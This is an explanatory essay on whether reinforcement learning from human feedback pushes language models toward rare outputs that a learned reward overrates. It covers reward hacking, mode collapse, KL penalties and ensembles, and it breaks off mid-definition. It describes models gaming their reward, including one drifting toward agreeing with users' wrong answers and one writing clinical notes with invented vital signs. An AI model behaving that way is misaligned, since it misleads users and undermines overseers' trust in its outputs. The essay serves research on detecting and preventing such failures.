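# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback drift toward rare bad outputs? The evidence from toy models

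## The training set-up and the failure in question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to score outputs roughly as those people would, and further training pushes the language model toward outputs that score well. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness, because people can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful even if they can't define a helpful answer.

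The release of ChatGPT made RLHF famous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook its author still revises, now treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Other parts include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer.

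The score in RLHF is an estimate of how people would rate an output, and it can be highest for an output they would rate worst. Does training then move the language model toward that output, even if the model almost never produced it at the start? This is hard to settle because it involves several separate questions.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Much later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and the reward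 model alone scored the answers. A team can collect fresh comparisons and repeat the cycle, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Why comparisons and not marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, tried asking for absolute scores and found that people struggled to give consistent ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. To turn comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers output $y$ to output $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

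$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Fitting means choosing the scores $r$ that make the observed choices as likely as possible. Since only differences between scores enter the formula, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change that likelihood.

The theory assumes that a ground-truth reward underlies the choices. This is the score an output deserves by the standard the designers care about. Nobody observes it directly. Training instead uses the learned reward, often called the "proxy reward", which is the score from the fitted model. A reward error is a difference between the two scores for some output.

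### One prompt, three outputs

For a given prompt, a language model amounts to a probability distribution over outputs. That distribution is the policy, and the starting policy is the one the model has before reinforcement learning begins. The smallest example that contains the failure has one prompt and three possible outputs:

| Output | Ground-truth reward | Learned reward | Starting probability |
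|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| Bad | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

Bad is a rare bad output because it has a very low starting probability and the lowest possible ground-truth reward, but the highest learned reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned rewards imply a 55% chance that a person would choose Bad over Good, while the ground-truth rewards imply 27%. The learned reward of 0.8 for Good is also an error, but it still correctly ranks Good above Middling.

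The starting policy has an average learned reward of about 0.65 and an average ground-truth reward of about 0.75. Bad contributes almost nothing to either average because it appears only once in a thousand samples.

### Raising the learned reward

A language model converts internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If output $y$ has the score $s(y)$, its logit, then a softmax policy gives it the probability

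$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{z} e^{s(z)}}$$

In the simplest case, the tabular policy, every output has its own logit, so training can change one logit without changing the others, though the probabilities must still add up to 1. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a policy whose outputs share parameters. Each logit is the inner product of the same parameter vector with a fixed list of the output's features, so a change that favours one output also favours outputs with similar features. Real language models share parameters far more heavily and compute an output's probability token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

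Policy gradient training changes the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, and it estimates that direction from the policy's own samples. *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert's chapter on these methods, describes a loop in which the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. The loop often repeats for thousands or millions of batches. Each update depends on the outputs' advantages, meaning their rewards minus the policy's current average reward. At the start of the example, Good has an advantage of about +0.15, Middling −0.15 and Bad +0.35. As the average rises, the advantage of any given output falls.

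Sampling makes training noisy, so Shang and colleagues use gradient flow for their proofs. This is the idealised limit of exact gradients and very small steps, in which training runs in continuous time. Developers usually train language models with small steps, which brings the idealisation closer to practice.

Most RLHF runs do not raise the learned reward alone. They subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and so maximise

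$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, a policy that always returned Good would have a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. A policy that always returned Bad would have a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9, so its penalty would be about ten times as large. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to preserve some randomness, keep the text coherent, and hold the policy near outputs on which the reward model was valid. Liu and colleagues warned that without the penalty, a policy can drift until it exploits the reward model's weaknesses and stops improving.

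### Three questions that often run together

Someone who worries about Bad might have any of three things in mind.

The table assumes that the learned reward scores Bad highest. In practice, the score depends on which comparisons people made and how the reward model generalizes from them. If people compare pairs of samples from the starting policy, Bad appears in about one comparison in 500.

With no penalty, the best policy under that reward always returns Bad, because Bad earns 1.0 and every other output earns less. With a penalty, whether the best policy chooses Bad depends on $\beta$, because that policy balances each output's learned reward against its starting probability.

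That policy is the optimum, but training may not reach it in a run of realistic length. The push on an output's logit scales with both its advantage and its probability. Bad has the largest advantage of the three outputs, but its probability is only 0.001.

A yes to one of these does not give a yes to the next, and the best-known formal definition in the area deals with none of the dynamics. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

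$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The example meets this condition because switching from always Good to always Bad raises the learned reward from 0.8 to 1.0 and cuts the ground-truth reward from 1 to 0.

Almost every pair of rewards is hackable under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every randomised policy, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. The pair in the example would still be hackable if someone corrected the error on Bad by setting its learned reward to 0. A policy that returns Good 60% of the time and Bad 40% beats always returning Middling on ground truth (0.6 against 0.5) but loses to it on learned reward (0.48 against 0.5). The starting probability of Bad doesn't affect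 whether the pair is hackable, even if it is one in a trillion. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that training takes, call their own definition arguably too strict, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later work should take into account how likely training is to encounter a given sequence of policies, which is the main issue for a rare bad output.

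Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also object to the strictness. Under their alternative, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the ground truth on the starting policy's own behaviour, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less ground-truth reward than the starting policy had. This excludes a "proxy" that is just the ground truth with its sign reversed. In the example, the learned and ground-truth rewards have a correlation of about 0.99 across samples from the starting policy, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary outputs would think it excellent. Yet the policy with the highest learned reward scores 0 on ground truth, against 0.75 at the start. Their test for a hackable reward concerns the optimal policy and does not establish whether training reaches it.

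In at least one real case, training went straight to the worst outputs. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. They had told their labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. But that reward was wrong about every output, so training pushed the model toward worse text wherever it started. A reward that is right about nearly all common outputs and wrong about one rare output gives the model a much weaker push toward that output.

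### Reward hacking and mode collapse

A looser definition of reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises during training while the ground-truth reward falls, is more convenient for following a run as it happens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it similarly, as a systematic shift of probability toward outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective. The choice of definition can change whether part of a run counts as reward hacking. If the ground-truth reward climbs from 0.75 to 0.95 and then falls to 0.80 while the learned reward keeps rising, the late stretch is reward hacking under the looser definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the policy is still better than the one it started from.

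Some rewards only accept or reject an output, as when unit tests check a program. A convenient measure for these rewards is the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong. If 40 programs pass the tests and 10 of them do not do the job, the hacked share is 25%.

Mode collapse is a different failure, though the two can occur together. In mode collapse, the policy's probability concentrates on one or a few outputs, whether good or bad. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the term to image generators and related models. Researchers first saw the effect in generative adversarial networks, whose generator would produce only a few of the kinds of example in its data. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an influential online post, applied the term to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that kept giving the same stock completions.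 The post has since been corrected to say that the model's training differed too much from RLHF to count as RLHF.

Even with only three outputs, reward hacking and collapse can occur separately. If training moves the policy to a probability of one third on each output, the average learned reward rises from 0.65 to 0.77 while the average ground-truth reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5. This is reward hacking without collapse, because the policy is as varied as three outputs allow. If training instead puts all the probability on Good, the learned reward rises to 0.8 and the ground-truth reward to 1, so the policy collapses completely without reward hacking. Both failures occur together only when the policy always returns Bad.

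Collapse onto Good may not be a failure when there is only one good output, but a prompt for a story or a list of ideas has many. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has such prompts in mind when it defines mode collapse as a focus on a few high-reward responses that suppresses equally valid alternatives. The average reward doesn't show this loss, because every surviving output still scores well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues more generally that quality metrics miss the collapse when they check one output at a time, and that only a measure of the whole distribution, such as its diversity, can reveal it.

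### Why researchers use toy settings

The three-output example is a toy setting, a model of training with few outputs, exact formulas and a ground truth that the researcher writes down. Real RLHF has none of these features. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 different outputs. Nobody can list them all, let alone find the one that the reward model overrates most.

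The lack of a ground truth is the more awkward gap. In their RLHF experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the large model for comparison because they had found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model too. In a toy setting, the true reward of each output is known by construction, and a researcher can change one number, such as the starting probability of Bad, and see exactly what follows.

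The toy models are limited by what they leave out. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove some of their results only for tabular policies, because guarantees of efficient training are hard to obtain for richer ones. Shang and colleagues allow shared parameters but use a single prompt, so what the model learns from one prompt cannot affect its outputs on another. Both teams assume exact gradients in their proofs, then test whether their conclusions hold in experiments on language models.

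Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from a group that studies alignment, simulates three-output policies much like the one above. It offers them explicitly as "intuition pumps" rather than as proof that language models behave the same way. Geodesic also warns that sampled updates can behave differently from exact ones. With exact gradients, Bad contributes at least slightly to every update, but a real run updates only on the outputs it samples. In a batch of 512, the size that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarisation, Bad would be missing about 60% of the time, even if every sample in the batch answered the same prompt.

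## Why a learned reward can overrate rare outputs

The table with Good, Middling and Bad starts from a wrong score for Bad. Such a score can arise even with careful labellers and a well-built reward model, because chance alone can put an output at the top when people have compared it only once or twice.

### One lucky comparison

The Bradley-Terry fit sets the score difference $d = r(y) - r(y')$ by maximum likelihood. If $y$ has met only $y'$ and has won $w$ of their $n$ comparisons, the fitted difference is

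$$\hat d = \log \frac{w}{n-w}$$

If an output wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the formula gives a score difference $d$ of about 1. If it wins its only comparison, the formula divides by zero. The likelihood of that win keeps rising with $d$, so no finite score fits best, and the output's score rises for as long as the fitting runs. If developers cap the scores, running the fit to completion puts the output's score at the cap.

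Suppose a rare output's true score is 1 below its rival's. The model treats human choices as noisy, so the output has a $1/(1+e)$, or 27%, chance of winning a single comparison. Of 1,000 such outputs with one comparison each, about 270 win and end up with an unbounded score, even though the labellers choose correctly 73% of the time, as the model predicts.

A policy that maximizes the learned reward picks one of the 270 overrated outputs rather than a typical member of the 1,000. Even with only ten such outputs, the chance that at least one is overrated is 96%. More comparisons help, but the policy will still favor any overrated outputs that remain. If each output has five comparisons with its rival, only 0.14% of them win all five, but that is still one or two outputs in 1,000. Finite errors cause the same problem. If every score had an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0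 and standard deviation 1, the largest of 1,000 errors would be about 3.2 (more if the errors were heavy-tailed).

Bad's true reward is 1 below Good's, so the same arithmetic applies. If people make 500 comparisons between pairs from the starting policy, Bad appears in one on average. There is a 12% chance that it appears in exactly one and wins, and its score then rises without limit, past Good's. There is a 37% chance that it never appears. In that case, a table of separate scores leaves Bad's score undetermined, while a neural reward model infers it from the features Bad shares with outputs that people did compare. With language models, most outputs never appear in a comparison, because people compare only a handful of the possible answers to any prompt.

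### The bandit analysis

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) formalizes the lucky comparison as a theorem. It reduces RLHF to a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner chooses among a fixed set of options ("arms"). Here the arms are the outputs for one prompt, and each has its own learned score.

If the probability that labellers see each pair stays fixed as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. Even a rare output will eventually appear often enough, as long as its chance of appearing is fixed and nonzero. Convergence also requires a chain of comparisons connecting every output to every other, and one score must be fixed at zero because only differences between scores matter.

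The negative result uses three outputs with true rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the third becomes rarer as the number of comparisons, $n$, grows. Each comparison sets the best output against the second with probability $1 - 1/n$ and against the third with probability $1/n$, so the third appears once on average for any $n$. For $n$ above 500, it appears exactly once with probability at least 0.36, and it then wins with probability above 0.26. So with probability at least 0.09, it wins its only comparison and its fitted score goes to infinity. The reward model's loss on fresh comparisons can then be arbitrarily large, and a policy that always returns the top-scoring output earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

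The 9% chance is for a single rare output. Zhu and colleagues remark that with more arms, the probability of overrating at least one rises close to 1. As a rough check, if 30 rare outputs each had an independent 9% chance of being overrated, at least one would be overrated 94% of the time. The negative theorem also seems to apply better to language models, which have so many possible outputs that any realistic dataset leaves some with one expected comparison or fewer.

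In simulations with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 outputs, the standard fit got worse at predicting true preferences as training on the same data continued. Zhu and colleagues then calculated the best policy under the learned reward for a range of KL penalties, and weakening the penalty eventually lowered the ground-truth reward. They ran only one random seed, and they note that the curve depends heavily on which comparisons are sampled. A bigger limitation for the present question is that their starting policy was uniform, so every output began with a probability of 5% or 10%. The overrated output was therefore rare only in the comparisons, while a rare bad output would also be rare in the policy.

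A developer can reduce the problem by stopping the fit early. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each output's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose output 1 has a true reward of 1, and outputs 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0. People compare outputs 1 and 2 a thousand times, and outputs 1 and 3 once. If output 3 wins its only comparison, its net count is +1, while output 1 has about +461 and still scores highest. The drawback is that scores now reflect how often people saw an output as well as how good it is. Output 2 has a net count of about −462, so it scores far below output 3, although the two are equally bad.

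Their own remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it replaces the label $y$ of a comparison (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with a mixture of the old label and the model's current prediction $\hat p$:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\hat p$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size, not the strength of the KL penalty. The scores for a pair with many comparisons match the observed win rate before the labels have moved much. If a pair has only one comparison, its label decays toward one half before the scores have moved much, and training then does little to separate the two scores. A rare output therefore keeps roughly its initial score.

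The method depends on stopping at the right time. If it runs to the end, every label reaches one half and all scores become equal. Zhu and colleagues devised a variant without this flaw, but it performed worse and overfitted in preliminary experiments. The original version avoided both failures in the bandit. It also worked with neural reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, where a 6-billion-parameter model supplied the ground truth. The ground-truth reward kept rising, while under the standard fit it began to fall within a few thousand steps.

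The explanation so far assumes that noise causes the wrong score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute. Smoothing would not remove that bias, because if labellers reliably prefer some kind of bad answer, the method learns that preference accurately.

### Low average error does not bound the damage

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether low error on such data guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, the shortfall from the best possible ground-truth reward, scaled so that the worst policy has regret 1. They call a data distribution safe if, for every reward model with average error below some $\epsilon$ on that distribution, a policy that is optimal under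 that model has regret below a chosen limit.

The three-output example shows how this can fail. If the learned reward scores Good and Middling correctly but gives Bad a score of 1.1, the average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.001 × 1.1, or 0.0011, which would pass almost any test. Yet the policy with the highest learned reward always returns Bad and has regret 1. To rule this out, a developer would have to bring the average error below 0.001, the starting probability of Bad.

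Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data distribution gives every possible output some probability, a small enough error $\epsilon$ in the reward model makes that distribution safe. But the $\epsilon$ they can guarantee is small enough shrinks with the probability of the rarest output, and they show that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. With 10^113 possible outputs, no developer could train a reward model accurately enough to meet that bound.

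Fluri and colleagues also fix $\epsilon$ and the regret limit in advance and ask which data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some high-regret policy uses only outputs that the data barely cover. If there are enough high-regret policies, no two of which share an output, every distribution is unsafe because there isn't enough probability to cover them all. For example, if safety requires each policy's outputs to make up at least 1% of the data, 101 such policies are enough. The paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The data may cover harmful answers in ordinary English but hardly any that replace each space with a cat emoji, and there are too many other odd styles to cover them all.

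A KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. The RLHF theorem covers a reward that is fitted with the Bradley-Terry model to the starting policy's outputs and then optimised with a KL penalty. Under the theorem, the data are unsafe if the starting policy gives every output some probability and every prompt has at least one output that is both bad enough and unlikely enough.

Rarity does not protect the policy here. Bad appears in one comparison in 500, so however high its score, it can raise the average error in predicted choice probabilities by only 0.002, yet a high enough score outweighs any fixed penalty. A rarer output needs a higher score, but the score needed grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity, while the share of comparisons that would reveal the error falls in direct proportion to its frequency. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026)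 describes this mismatch in statistical terms. Ordinary regression weights errors by how common the outputs are in the reference data, but KL-penalised optimisation also multiplies those weights by an exponential of the reward.

These are worst-case results, and one adversarial reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe. Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning as a black box and don't estimate how likely it is to produce such a model, though they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. Zhu and colleagues give a probability, but only for a table of separate scores. Neither result gives the chance that a neural reward model overrates a particular rare answer.

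### Moving the reward model with the policy

An obvious reply is to correct the reward model wherever the policy goes. The cheapest way reuses the old comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a problem that extra data from the starting policy may not solve. A reward model with limited capacity cannot match the true reward everywhere, so the best fit on the starting policy's outputs generally differs from the best fit on a later policy's outputs. (Zhu and colleagues' consistency theorem avoids this by giving each output its own score.)

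They therefore refit the reward model, weighting each old comparison by the product of its two outputs' probability ratios (current policy divided by starting policy). If training has raised Bad from 0.001 to 0.1 and Good from 0.5 to 0.8, a comparison between them counts 160 times as much as before. Reweighting helps if the old data contain a fair sample of such comparisons, but it has no effect if they contain none, and it magnifies the lucky win if that is the only one. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove reflects the same problem more generally, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

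In a two-dimensional toy task with a very small reward network, reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while standard training stalled. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for human judges. The weights probably don't explain all of this improvement. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in the language experiments, which shrinks even a ratio of a million to about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's policy instead of the starting policy. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, while the full method reached 72%.

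New comparisons can supply information that the old data lack. If Bad has reached a probability of 0.1, then 500 new comparisons include about 90 between Bad and something else, enough to put its score well below Good's. But if the policy has already collapsed onto Bad, both outputs in nearly every new pair are Bad, and such pairs give no information about Good. Drawing one output of each pair from the starting policy would avoid this problem.

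In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. After the first round, policies far from the start (a KL divergence above roughly 200) had negative ground-truth scores. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that distance, although some overoptimisation remained under every design and the gains tapered off after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting each round from the original policy. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover from earlier overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, which left the policy producing too few different outputs to learn from a corrected reward.

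Retraining the reward model can also fail while the policy is still changing. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a policy that exploits one error and has moved on to the next by the time the reward model has been corrected. In one of their toy models, an action is a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affect the true reward. The reward model is linear, although the true reward is a sharp peak. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise the learned reward, and the true reward fell even though the reward model was updated at every step.

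One proposal is to add a term to the policy's objective that accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the next reward model. A practical version lowers an output's score if, judging by the latest retraining, the reward model had overrated it. On a 1-billion-parameter language model, this version beat standard retraining in 55% of the comparisons that had a winner, and a version with access to the ground truth won 63%.

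But their own follow-up tests suggest more ordinary remedies. In a second toy model with a small neural reward model, widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the failure. This reward model learned from the true rewards of single sampled actions, not from comparisons. Keeping all past samples let standard training approach the optimum, while keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. That agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result on pooling. These toy models also have continuous actions, so the policy can move gradually toward an overrated region, which it can't do when the overrated output is isolated and has a probability of one in a billion.

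Even a perfect correction to the reward model may fix only one output. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a game in which the policy finds the biggest exploit and developers then refit the reward model to all the human data collected so far. If each output has its own separate score and 270 outputs are overrated, removing one exploit per round would take 270 rounds. A neural reward model should need fewer rounds when the exploits have something in common. The limited evidence from production is mixed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a deployed chat system, found that each new batch of comparisons improved the reward model mainly on that batch, without undoing what it had learned from earlier batches.

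Some current developers don't retrain the reward model at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model and collects no new labels, so nobody compares outputs from the policy being trained. It runs RLHF as the last stage of training to limit how long the policy can exploit the reward.

### Asking several reward models

Ensembles of reward models are meant to detect a bad score without new data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models and combined their scores using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The average offers little protection, because one very high score can pull it up. The other two rules are more promising, because an output then needs either high scores from all five models or close agreement among them.

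They tested this with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. When the policy drew up to 12,500 answers and returned the highest-scoring one, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation. Under PPO, the usual policy gradient method in RLHF, the rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

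In a table of separate scores, an ensemble would not catch Bad if Bad had won its only comparison. The five models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so training on that win would send Bad's score to infinity in all five, and taking the lowest score would not help. Training each model on its own random resample of the data would leave the lucky comparison out of at least one model about 90% of the time, but Coste and colleagues used all the data for every model because smaller training sets gave worse reward models.

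Disagreement is more informative when nobody has compared the output and each model's score is a guess. If each model had an independent 30% chance of overrating it, all five would do so only 0.24% of the time. Among 1,000 such outputs, all five would still overrate two or three, which the policy could find, and models that share data and architecture are unlikely to make independent errors. Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models from successive rounds, which were trained on different comparisons, and found no significant gain over the latest model alone. Taking the lowest score became more competitive when they used larger reward models.

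### From a high score to a sampled output

Zhu and colleagues assume that policy gradient training reaches the best policy for the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues build optimality into their definition of safety. In both analyses, the overrated output matters because an optimiser would choose it, and neither analysis depends on how an actual training run would find it. Bad could start with a probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion and have the same unbounded score.

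The language experiments on retraining and ensembles involve real training, but they mostly track average reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. That average could fall because the policy found a rare output, or because of small errors on outputs that were common from the start. If a run never samples Bad, and updates on other outputs do not raise Bad's probability, Bad's score has no effect on the policy, however high it is.

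## The best policy under a flawed reward

Suppose an optimiser could compare every possible policy at once, without having to sample Bad first to find its score. With no KL penalty, it would choose the policy that always returns Bad, regardless of Bad's ground-truth reward or starting probability.

### The best penalised policy

With a penalty, the best policy depends on $\beta$. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the standard solution with a Lagrange multiplier. If a policy gives output $y$ slightly more probability, the penalised objective changes at the rate

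$$r(y) - \beta\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)$$

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every output, since otherwise shifting probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting it to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Outputs with equal learned rewards keep their starting proportions, and an output that starts at exactly zero stays there. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and the same $\beta$ of 0.1 may be a much weaker penalty in one paper than in another.

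In the example, the ratio of Bad to Good under the best policy is

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{Bad})}{\pi^*(\text{Good})} = \frac{0.001}{0.5}\, e^{(1.0-0.8)/\beta} = \frac{e^{0.2/\beta}}{500}$$

Bad overtakes Good when $\beta$ falls below $0.2/\ln 500$, or about 0.032. The change around that point is fairly abrupt:

| β | Good | Middling | Bad | Average ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% | 42.4% | 0.1% | 0.79 |
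| 0.1 | 93.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.90 |
| 0.032 | 49.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 0.02 |

A moderate penalty works well here. The average ground-truth reward starts at 0.75, peaks at about 0.97 when $\beta$ is near 0.085, and drops below its starting value only when $\beta$ is under about 0.039. The learned reward rises with each row of the table as the penalty weakens, so a developer who watched only that number would keep weakening the penalty.

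For any overrated output $b$ and its best honest rival $g$, the threshold is

$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(g)}{\ln\left(\pi_0(g)/\pi_0(b)\right)}$$

The threshold is proportional to the size of the error, but again depends only logarithmically on how rare Bad is. If Bad started out a billion times rarer, at one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would fall from 0.032 to 0.0074, an improvement for the developer of about a factor of four.

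Gans gives his own three-output example, which he calls a rare "hack". The starting probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes acceptability (weight 0.6) with a spurious feature (weight 0.4), on which the outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The learned rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward by a narrow margin. Learned reward and true acceptability still have a correlation of about 0.88 across samples from the starting policy.

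Average acceptability starts at 0.743. Gans shows that it tends to 0.4 as the penalty vanishes, so a weak enough penalty leaves the policy worse than it began. With his numbers, this happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.008. When $\beta$ is near 0.035, the best policy has an average acceptability of about 0.86. The range of harmful penalties is narrow because the hack leads by only 0.02 in reward, even though it starts out 20 times as common as Bad.

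Overrated outputs can add up even when each one is rare. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse one good output and $K$ bad ones that share a total starting probability of $\epsilon$. The reward model scores every bad output $\gamma$ above the good one. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse), the bad outputs together become more likely than the good one when $\beta$ falls below $\gamma/\ln((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$. This threshold does not depend on $K$, so a million overrated outputs with a starting probability of one in a billion each affect the end point as much as one output at one in a thousand.

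They also computed the optimal policy for a real language model answering trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The team restricted the model to two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, and it initially gave the user's answer 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a model they had prompted to favour agreement with the user. Applying the tilt exactly, with $\beta$ = 0.25 in the present notation, raised that rate to 37.7%. The starting probabilities came from a real model, but the team deliberately made the reward flawed and did no training, so the test shows where the optimum lies but not whether training would reach it.

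The formula also helps find bad outputs. If developers ask experts to label samples from the starting policy, most of those samples will be good. After 256 such labels in the trivia test, the computed error was still above 33%. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead drew outputs from an "envelope", a distribution made by taking the highest probability that any plausible correction of the reward could give each output at the end point, then rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error fell to 2.1%.

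They then tried the idea in an actual training run, on a model that wrote clinical notes. The reward model overrated notes with invented vital signs, and 1.6% of the original model's notes contained at least three. After the team revised the reward using eight labelled notes from the original model and trained against it, the share rose to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from the envelope instead, the share fell to 1.0%. At a starting rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight can easily contain no such notes, but almost every large training batch will contain some.

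The tilt cannot raise a probability of zero, but the starting policy usually gives bad outputs some probability. A model that learns to imitate careful people keeps a little probability on things they would never do, because its training data can't rule them out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an optimiser can "seize on esoteric possibilities" of this kind. It suggests measuring divergence from a deliberately pessimistic imitator, which assigns probability to an action only if every plausible account of a careful person does. However, there may be no policy close to such an imitator, so the system would sometimes have to ask a human for help.

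### Extreme errors at almost no cost

Every reward so far has been between 0 and 1, and a KL penalty of some strength has kept the policy safe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the penalty still helps when the errors have no upper limit. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the ground-truth reward, which they call utility, and $X$ is the error. The answer depends on how often the starting policy produces outputs with very large errors.

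Write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability that a random quantity exceeds $x$. The quantity is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

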